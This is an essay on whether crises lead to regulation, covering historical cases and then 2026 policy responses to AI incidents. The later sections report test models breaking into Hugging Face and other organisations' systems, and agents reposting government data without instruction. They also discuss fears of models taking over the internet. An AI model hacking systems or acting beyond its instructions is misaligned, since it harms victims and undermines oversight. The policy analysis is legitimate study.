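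None of the bills before Congress would necessarily have prevented the deaths. They would have given the FDA stronger grounds to seize a dangerous drug already on sale, but would not have required anyone to test it before it was sold. Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman therefore wrote a rule requiring companies to send the government evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the secretary of agriculture objected. Congress added the rule to the pending bill, and President Roosevelt signed the bill on 25 June 1938.

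The law's most important safeguard was therefore written after the crisis, and the older bill let Congress enact it quickly. The deaths did little to help the rest of the bill. A few months later, in early 1938, Congress left control of drug advertising with the Federal Trade Commission, which Cavers considered his side's main defeat. The apple growers also won part of what they wanted.

It is less certain that the deaths got the bill passed. According to the FDA's history, public outcry "propelled the bill itself through Congress". Cavers thought some new law had been likely all along, and doubted that most people ever heard of the bill. By his count, the New York Times put it on the front page once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Cavers had helped write the bill, so he had reason to credit persistence over luck. But so little front-page coverage is hard to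 reconcile with a great public outcry about the bill itself.

### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

Scientists began proposing international control of nuclear weapons before the public knew that anyone was building them. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project and start negotiating. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, recount that Bohr left their meeting believing he had impressed Roosevelt, who in fact saw him mainly as a possible security risk.

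Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made another attempt on 11 June 1945. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) warned of an arms race and wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb before using it on a city. They asked the government to treat the bomb's use as a matter of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005), but the United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks later.

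The bombings made drastic proposals respectable. In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, which turned to a group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. By March they had produced the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The consultants did not believe that inspectors could catch a country secretly diverting material from its own reactors, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines, the refineries and every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. Countries could still run power stations on "denatured" fuel that was supposed to be useless for weapons, but such fuel is not technically possible.

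President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, largely because conservatives in Congress approved of him. Baruch refused to be a mere "messenger boy" for the report and changed it:

| Subject | Acheson–Lilienthal Report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mining and refining | The new authority owns and runs them | Mostly private companies, under inspection or licence |
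| Violations | The balance of plants among countries limits the danger | Swift punishment, which no country can veto |
| First step | Setting up the authority, with American bombs and plants transferred in stages | A survey of Soviet resources, with no matching disclosure by the United States |

Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium supplies and the state of its research, and that Baruch's plan required it to show both at the start. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that the United States destroy its bombs within three months of a treaty taking effect. On 30 December, ten members of the UN's atomic commission voted for Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, according to a newspaper report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet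 Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Baruch's changes made agreement less likely, but the original report would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined". Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have exposed Soviet secrets to a rival that already had the bomb. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* says that in August 1945 Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. A loyal diplomat's memory is not strong evidence by itself, but the programme's early start supports it.

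As advocates of preparation recommend, the scientists had started early, written a detailed proposal and persuaded a government to adopt much of it. But a treaty also needed the consent of a rival government. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the United Nations dissolved its atomic commission in 1952. Five years later, governments created the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which proved useful in a crisis its founders had not planned for.

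### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began on 28 March 1979. It released very little radiation, but the presidential commission that investigated it found serious failings in how companies trained operators and how regulators supervised plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rules on training and emergency planning. The companies that ran the reactors knew that another accident at any plant could ruin them all, and in December they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

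INPO wrote operating standards and sent teams, including experienced staff from other companies, to inspect each plant. It then compared the results, which put pressure on the managers of the worst plants. No campaigner had spent years promoting this design. INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, and much of its strict approach to training came from the US Navy's nuclear programme. Counting laws leaves out INPO, though Birkland is right that the accident produced less legislation than the Exxon Valdez spill.

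Other governments asked for reports and sent observers but did not negotiate a treaty. The accident had harmed nobody abroad and exposed faults that the United States could correct on its own, so they did not pursue one. From 1982 the IAEA offered to send international safety teams to any plant whose government invited them. In 1984 and 1985 it also published voluntary guidelines on helping a country after a nuclear accident and on warning its neighbours.

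Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. The accident showed governments that no general treaty obliged a country to warn others about an accident like this. Experts met at the IAEA in July to draft one, using the agency's existing guidelines. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a country to report an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and provide help.

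This would almost certainly have taken longer without the IAEA. The Soviet Union was already a member, and during the Cold War neither side would readily have attended a conference run by the other. The agency also employed nuclear engineers and treaty lawyers. For comparison, the 1997 treaty banning landmines took 14 months, and people remember it as unusually fast.

The nuclear industry also drew on an existing remedy after Chernobyl. In 1989 reactor operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which adopted inspections by fellow operators from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a system American companies had improvised after the Three Mile Island accident.

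The two conventions that were adopted quickly required little of governments, however. A country can warn its neighbours promptly and still run dangerous reactors. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and imposes no penalties.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl. The IAEA still existed and the source of the radiation was clear, yet governments agreed only on a voluntary action plan that September. Switzerland later proposed amending the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety to set stricter goals for new reactors and use them as a guide for improving old ones. In 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

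One reason for the difference is that the treaties on warning and assistance already existed, so governments had no easy reform left to adopt. Most of the fallout also landed in Japan or the Pacific. The remaining proposals would have cost money in every country with old reactors, including several that opposed the Swiss amendment.

### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly break down near the ground, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, each of which can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but producers fought wider limits for a decade.

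People often tell the rest as a simple story in which scientists found a hole in the ozone layer and governments agreed to close it. The dates don't quite fit:

1. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a UN treaty on protecting the ozone layer that set no limits on CFCs. They also agreed to negotiate limits, with 1987 as the target.
2. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third each spring.
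3. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.
4. Two weeks later, scientists announced measurements from aircraft that strongly implicated CFCs in the hole.

The ozone hole was therefore discovered after governments had scheduled the negotiations, and they signed before anyone had firmly established what caused it. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the talks were based on the general theory of ozone loss and that the hole played no direct part in them. He may have underestimated its effect on public pressure, which can influence negotiations without being recorded in the minutes.

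Several other things had changed by 1987. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had said in 1986 that it could develop substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It preferred international limits to American ones that would spare its European competitors. The Reagan administration generally opposed regulation, but Secretary of State George Shultz supported a strong treaty. Mostafa Tolba, who ran the UN Environment Programme, brokered compromises among the other governments.

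The negotiators also made the treaty easy to strengthen, or corrigible in Collingridge's sense. Its members must review the scientific evidence at least every four years, and a large enough majority can tighten existing limits for everyone without a new round of ratification. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Its first version was too weak, and governments used this flexibility to tighten it. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely and created a fund to help poorer countries comply. Countries have since phased out about 98% of ozone-depleting substances, compared with 1990 levels.

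### What officials took off the shelf after September 11

The political scientist Amy Zegart examined a dozen studies from the decade before the attacks of September 11, 2001. The studies made 340 recommendations for improving American intelligence agencies. By the time of the attacks, the government had fully carried out 35 and done nothing about 268.

Since the 1950s, several commissions and members of Congress had proposed versions of a plan to put a single official, separate from the head of the CIA, in charge of all the intelligence agencies. Congress took more than three years to act on the idea even after the September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. A national commission published its account of the attacks in July 2004, victims' families lobbied for its recommendations, and both presidential candidates had to respond before the November election. Congress created a director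 of national intelligence that December, but the Defense Department's allies in Congress had limited the director's power over the department's own intelligence agencies, which spent most of the intelligence budget.

Officials also used a plan that was unrelated to the attackers. In January 1998 the Project for the New American Century, a think tank, published a letter urging President Clinton to remove Iraq's Saddam Hussein from power. Congress made this official policy later that year, but it provided for aid to Iraqi opposition groups and did not authorise an invasion. George W. Bush criticised nation-building in his 2000 presidential campaign. Several of the letter's signatories joined his administration, including the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, but theirs was one of several views within it.

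The attacks strengthened their position. Iraq had not taken part, but officials were now very afraid that terrorists might obtain biological or nuclear weapons, and Iraq had once run programmes to develop both. Voters had not been demanding an invasion before the administration began arguing for one. The United States invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of such weapons.

The State Department organised the Future of Iraq Project, in which Iraqi exiles and American officials planned for the period after Saddam Hussein's fall. But the Defense Department ran the occupation and made little use of the project. Officials chose among the available plans, and the one they neglected might have reduced the damage from the one they adopted.

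It is hard to say how much the 1998 letter contributed. Bush and Vice President Dick Cheney might have reached the same decision from fear and faulty intelligence alone. At a minimum, the earlier campaign meant that senior officials did not have to work out a case for removing Saddam Hussein from scratch. This kind of reuse is expected under Kingdon's framework, but it means that a policy prepared in advance is not necessarily good, or even relevant to the event that made it possible.

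### Five proposed conditions

People who study warning shots have proposed five conditions that help a crisis lead to an international agreement: existing institutions, a clear link between the harm and its cause, harm that crosses borders, political alignment and available remedies. The table shows how these conditions apply to the cases above. Cross-border harm matters less in three of the cases, because two are American laws and one is a war.

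| Case | Existing institutions | Clear attribution | Cross-border harm | Political alignment | Available remedies | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug law, 1938 | Yes, the FDA | Yes | No | Partial | Partial; the main safeguard came later | Binding national law |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Weak; the UN was new | Yes | Yes, as a threat | No | Yes, but disputed | No agreement |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Yes | No | Partial | Partial | New rules, INPO, no treaty |
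| Chernobyl, 1986 | Yes, the IAEA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for warning and assistance | Two binding conventions |
| Ozone hole, 1985–87 | Yes, the UN Environment Programme | Not until after signing | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | Partial; substitutes were years away | Binding protocol |
| Intelligence reform, 2001–04 | Yes | Yes | Yes, attackers from abroad | Only by 2004 | Yes | Binding national law |
| Iraq, 2001–03 | Yes | No; Iraq was not involved | Yes, attackers from abroad | Yes in Washington, no at the UN | Yes for war, neglected for the occupation | Invasion |
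| Fukushima, 2011 | Yes, the IAEA | Yes | Little | No | Yes, but costly | Voluntary action plan |

Whether a remedy was available does not distinguish the successes from the failures. Every case in the table had some kind of remedy, including the two where governments failed to reach a binding agreement, and the remedies that succeeded were often incomplete. Clear attribution does not distinguish them either. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without being sure what had caused the ozone hole, and the United States invaded a country that had not attacked it.

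Political alignment fits the results best, but it is easiest to see in hindsight, as is the readiness of Kingdon's streams. For example, in early 1985 few people would have described the Reagan administration as aligned with environmental regulators.

The table also can't show how the conditions work together, because five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways and the table has only eight rows. People derived the conditions partly from Chernobyl and the ozone hole, so we should expect those two cases to fit.

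### Why famous cases overstate the value of preparation

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) calls it "commonplace" to say that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. But a crisis usually becomes a famous example because a law followed. The 2014 Ebola epidemic prompted many calls for better international coordination but no new binding agreement, and it appears much less often in lists of warning shots.

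A made-up example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 100 crises occur, 80 of them with a ready proposal and 20 without, and that reform follows in 20:

| | Reform | No reform | Share reformed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ready proposal | 16 | 64 | 20% |
| No ready proposal | 4 | 16 | 20% |

Having a ready proposal made no difference to whether reform happened. But someone who studied only the 20 reforms would find that 80% of them had one, and might conclude that preparation explained their success. The mistake comes from leaving out the 64 proposals that were never adopted, which are the hardest to find. Historians rarely write about bills that died in committee, and many proposals never become bills. Zegart's count is useful because she started with the recommendations and then checked what had happened to them.

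Unrecorded proposals could also hide a real benefit of preparation. If groups mostly prepare for politically difficult problems, their success rate might be low but still higher than it would have been without the work. Preparation can also look more effective than it is, because people may put more effort into a proposal when they can see that officials already want it.

It is also sometimes unclear whether the proposal that became law is the same one that was prepared. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress strengthened the 1938 drug law by requiring makers of new drugs to get the FDA's active approval and to show that the drugs worked. *New Rules for New Drugs* points out that nobody had questioned whether thalidomide worked. Senator Estes Kefauver, who had been investigating the drug industry since 1959,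 mainly over high prices, wanted proof of effectiveness for other reasons. The law could count as a success for preparation because it adopted an existing idea, or equally as a failure because Congress dropped Kefauver's main proposals on prices and patents.

### What a fair sample would need

A better test would begin with crises and proposals, before anyone knew which had led to laws. Birkland's work comes closest for crises. Researchers would have to add several things:

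- They would choose events by a fixed measure of harm or alarm, such as the number of deaths or of news stories, and include those that people have forgotten.
- For each event, they would collect the proposals that existed on the day before it, from dated bills, commission reports and technical guidelines.
- People who did not know the outcome would judge how finished each proposal was and whether it addressed the cause of the harm.
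- Others would follow events for a set period, perhaps five years, and record which provisions governments adopted, dropped or added.
- The sample would include quiet years, because governments sometimes act without a disaster. They agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, for example, before any country had stationed one there.

Even a careful study would need many cases. Suppose reform follows 20% of crises without a ready proposal and 40% of crises with one, which would be a large effect. Researchers would need about 80 crises of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual standard of statistical significance. Nuclear power has had far fewer serious accidents than that, so researchers would have to combine earthquakes, medicines, oil spills and reactors, and then decide how well an average across such different fields applies to any one of them.

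## What the 2026 AI incidents did to existing proposals

The AI incidents of 2026 would be a useful addition to such a sample, because most of the proposals they revived were made before the public heard of any incident. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into the systems of the company Hugging Face. Within a day, Fortune (2026) published an article on whether this "warning shot" would finally lead to regulation. By early December California had passed new laws on AI audits and the leading companies had made voluntary promises to the White House, but Congress had passed nothing comparable.

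### What people had proposed by June

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for much of what other people demanded after July. He cited the Collingridge dilemma in explaining why Anthropic had mostly supported disclosure laws until then. In 2023 and 2024, he argued, nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so a detailed law might have missed them.

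By June he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, mainly because Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models were a serious threat to computer security. He took the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft, as his model:

- Qualified outside testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
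- The government could block a model's release if the tests showed unacceptable risks.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

Amodei wrote that safety advocates had so far focused on modest measures, including ones that would "tee up a fast reaction in the future". This resembles Friedman's advice about keeping ideas available.

Governments had also acted before an incident. Parekh (2026) recalls in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. On 6 July, fifteen days before OpenAI's disclosure, Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law requiring yearly independent audits.

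### The disclosures

No state law required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face incident. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, explains that California's and New York's laws cover only incidents that could cause deaths or catastrophic damage. Nobody was hurt in this incident, and the financial damage was small. New York's law had also not yet taken effect. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal think tank, told Booth that under such laws "only the most grievous incidents will actually be reported".

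An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act might have covered the incident. Its sponsor, Alex Bores, said the text the legislature passed in 2025 would have required disclosure. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm a16z for the later change. Bores had fought the industry over the bill, so he is not neutral. If he is right, the legislature had approved a suitable rule a year in advance, but the governor and lawmakers removed it before the kind of event it was meant for. Preparing a proposal early also gives its opponents time to weaken it.

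Other companies soon disclosed incidents. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case about a week later. Google confirmed, after the Wall Street Journal asked, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. Australian prime minister Anthony Albanese then revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June. He complained that the company had taken too long to tell his government.

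On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the agents collected only public information, though in one case they reposted it elsewhere without being instructed to. In October Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

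Disclosures increased after July as companies searched their records and reporters asked questions, but this does not mean that misbehaviour suddenly rose. The Google and Australian cases happened before July, and an OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. The Anthropic, Meta and Google cases are also less independent than they seem, because the same start-up, Irregular, ran the tests in all three.

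People also disagreed about what kind of problem the incidents revealed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former auditor of safety-critical systems, thought technology companies' security fell far below the standards of a nuclear plant. If she is right, the obvious remedy is stricter isolation during tests. Amodei thought the models' behaviour was the greater worry, and that better containment would not be enough as the models became more capable. Both descriptions can be true, but a legislator who accepts only Khlaaf's has little reason to slow AI development.

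### From a staff letter to "pace the frontier"

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta made the first organised demand in a one-sentence letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Notebookcheck soon counted 1,293 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* gives most of the credit to Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, which in Kingdon's terms were the policy entrepreneurs.

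OpenAI had meanwhile paused its most advanced training. Condon dates this first pause to July. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had moved resources to safety work.

Opponents were also organising. In August, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, 2026).

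Much of the political response then came within five days in September. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) covers the resignation and the events in Congress:

- **8 September:** Jacob Coxon, who was resigning as a researcher at Anthropic, said that Anthropic and OpenAI were more focused on beating each other than on safety.
- **9 September:** OpenAI declared that a policy window was open, and Governor Newsom signed two California laws on AI audits.
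- **10 September:** Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked the company to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about its models' risks.
- **The same week:** Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban "superintelligent AI" and pause advanced development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. Representative Greg Casar agreed to sponsor it in the House.
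- **12 September:** Amodei called on the industry to slow down.

Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for his call in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which he thought the models had acted like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of models could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

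He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not ask them to stop training models. Outside evaluators would confirm that each model was safe by working inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic committed to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

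Amodei also said a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause. He thought researchers would have had little use for the extra time, because they could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones that existed then. On this view, a proposal can be ready before it would be useful. Supporters of the pause could answer that the letter made the idea familiar, which Kingdon calls "softening up."

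Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", and promised evaluators the same access. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Elon Musk also agreed. Parekh reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, did too.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagrees with Amodei mainly about limits on the pace of development. In August he thought laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, but by mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He and Amodei argued their cases at the same San Francisco conference on 15 September, where Huang's advice was "Run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits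 to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). He also said in a CBS interview that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, within hours of disclosing what its agents had done on government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had safety concerns.

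In late November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress base a law on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He had asked for tests and audits in June, but the evaluators, speed limits and pacing were new. In June he had thought it too early for measures much stronger than those he was then proposing. Huang gave his own views in testimony to Congress about a week after Amodei's proposal. Siegler (2026), in *Jensen's Testimony • Dario's Pacing Thoughts*, judged that the testimony helped neither Huang nor the industry.

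### OpenAI's change of position

OpenAI used Kingdon's term "policy window" in its own campaign. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), published on 9 September, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety requirements and, until Congress acted, more state laws. He also wanted common standards among the leading laboratories and compatible international standards, including ones for when development should slow or stop.

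Lehane endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, on independent assessments of AI
- AB 1405, on the people who audit it
- AB 1864, on companies that make synthetic DNA
- SB 1119, on children who use companion chatbots

He admitted that "some of these bills we did not endorse in the past", without saying which. He gave "the recent jump in capabilities" as the reason and did not mention Hugging Face by name, but one rule he proposed closely fits the Hugging Face incident. If a model under development or evaluation broke through another organisation's security and got into protected systems or confidential information, its developer would have to notify the victim promptly in writing.

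California's legislature had already passed all four bills when OpenAI endorsed them, so the endorsement could have influenced only the governor, who signed two of them that day. It may matter more for later bills, whose opponents can no longer count on OpenAI's support. Lehane also hoped that states would adopt similar laws until Congress made them national, which he called "reverse federalism". That would suit OpenAI, which already operates under the existing state template.

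Lehane's statement that the window was open was also an attempt to keep it open, since he wanted Congress to act before it adjourned and urgency helped his case. But others had the same impression. A week later, Gonzalez (2026) reported in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* that experts feared the chance to regulate would soon disappear as the midterm elections approached.

### Where the main proposals stood in December

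The table covers the proposals that people discussed most after July. The second column gives prominent earlier versions, since it is rarely possible to prove who thought of something first.

| Proposal | Earlier versions | Who took it up after July | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | EU AI Act (2024); California's SB 53 and New York's original RAISE Act (2025) | Lehane, for notice to victims; Presidents Trump and Xi, for a channel between governments | Law for the gravest incidents; notice to victims proposed; US–China channel announced |
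| Independent assessment | A version of California's SB 1047 (2024); Illinois's SB 315 (6 July 2026) | Newsom, Amodei, Altman, the White House | Law in Illinois, with audits from 2028; voluntary in California and under the White House accord |
| Mandatory national safety requirements in the United States | *Frontier AI Regulation* and the Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan (2023); Amodei's June essay | Lehane, Newsom, Sanders and Casar, Amodei | Proposed |
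| Agreed conditions for slowing down | The open letter calling for a pause and Anthropic's safety policy (2023); the Seoul commitments (2024) | Staff of the AI companies, Amodei, Altman, Lehane | Voluntary; each company decides for itself |
| International agreement | Bletchley declaration (2023) | Lehane, Amodei, Trump and Xi, the British government | US–China dialogue under way; wider agreement proposed |

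All five ideas had been circulating since at least 2024. Details such as embedded evaluators and speed limits on self-improvement were added after July.

The proposals that moved furthest needed the fewest people to agree. Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone else's agreement, and had begun working with them by late November. A shared rule for slowing down requires competitors to trust each other, and an international rule requires rival governments to trust each other. After Chernobyl, governments likewise agreed quickly only on the less demanding treaties.

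### What California signed

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. A state agency will oversee independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the law sets requirements for these organisations' expertise, methods and independence.

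Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out audits that companies need to comply with state law. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own audit standards while national and international ones were still developing.

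Neither law requires a frontier AI developer to undergo an audit. California created a system for approving assessors, whereas Illinois had already created a duty to hire one. The two could eventually complement each other, but under SB 813 a company can still decline outside assessment in California.

The politicians involved linked the laws to the news. McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said people had learned "just this week" that the most powerful AI systems posed real threats to humanity. Newsom was more careful, saying in a statement quoted in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) that recent incidents "reinforce what California has long recognized". McNerney's office also acknowledged that the law carried out a recommendation from the governor's expert panel.

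Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September. According to *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the bill will require companies that sell synthetic genes to verify their customers' identity and check what genetic material they send out. These requirements are unrelated to a model hacking into a company, but OpenAI included the bill in its response to the new situation as a protection against biological attacks planned with AI, a kind of reuse Kingdon would have expected.

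### Washington, Beijing and London

President Trump's position changed several times in ten weeks. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Later that month he met President Xi Jinping of China and agreed to share information on AI's dangers. In *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), Axios described the result as a regular dialogue with a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

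On 29 September, the leaders of six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The promises are voluntary, though Open Magazine reported in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that the administration was considering making them legally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

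The accord's title reflects a dispute over what to call AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House* that Huang led a push there to rename AI "super intelligence". The next day Newsom signed an order declaring that California would keep calling it artificial intelligence. Unlike the broader definition of nanotechnology, the new name has not visibly changed which risks people discuss.

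On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported.

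Trump had moved from dismissing the danger to setting up a task force to deal with it, but he had not accepted binding rules. Downs would expect the task force to outlast the public's alarm. If it does, it could still matter, because it would give officials a continuing reason to collect information about AI risk.

Talks with China continued in Shenzhen in November. Trump said the two countries had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The incident channel is more concrete and resembles the duty to warn that governments adopted after Chernobyl, but neither country has published a treaty text requiring it to use the channel.

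On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Most of these subjects had already come up at the Bletchley summit and in the laws that followed it. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for one in September. Britain may therefore end up waiting for an agreement that its most important ally is unwilling to make binding.

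### The case against slowing down

Trump objected mainly on the grounds of competition with China, telling reporters that critics wanted to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot". People who disliked the July staff letter also called it naive about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

The strength of this objection depends on the size of the lead. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If the Americans halve their pace for a year, they make six months of progress while the Chinese make twelve, so the lead shrinks to two months. If they stop for a year, they end up four months behind. Amodei hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. A delay that long would erase an eight-month lead unless China slowed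 down too.

Chinese companies would probably not keep exactly the same pace if they depend on American chips or learn from American models. Amodei wants to keep export controls, which would help preserve the American lead, while seeking an agreement with China. His plan therefore relies on China accepting limits from a government that is also restricting its access to technology. Trump's argument also has a weakness, because a country that really leads "by a lot" has more room to slow down than one that is barely ahead.

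Antitrust law is a separate obstacle because it generally forbids competitors to agree to limit output. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support. According to Lawfare, companies might still want an agreement because each may think itself more careful than its rivals and so keep going, which is why no laboratory paused in 2023. But Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and suggest how companies could structure safety talks in the meantime. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was itself an illegal agreement.

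This objection is strong against a private agreement between companies on speed. It is much weaker against embedded evaluators or incident reporting, which a company can adopt alone. It hardly applies to a statute, because companies that obey the same law have not made a deal with one another.

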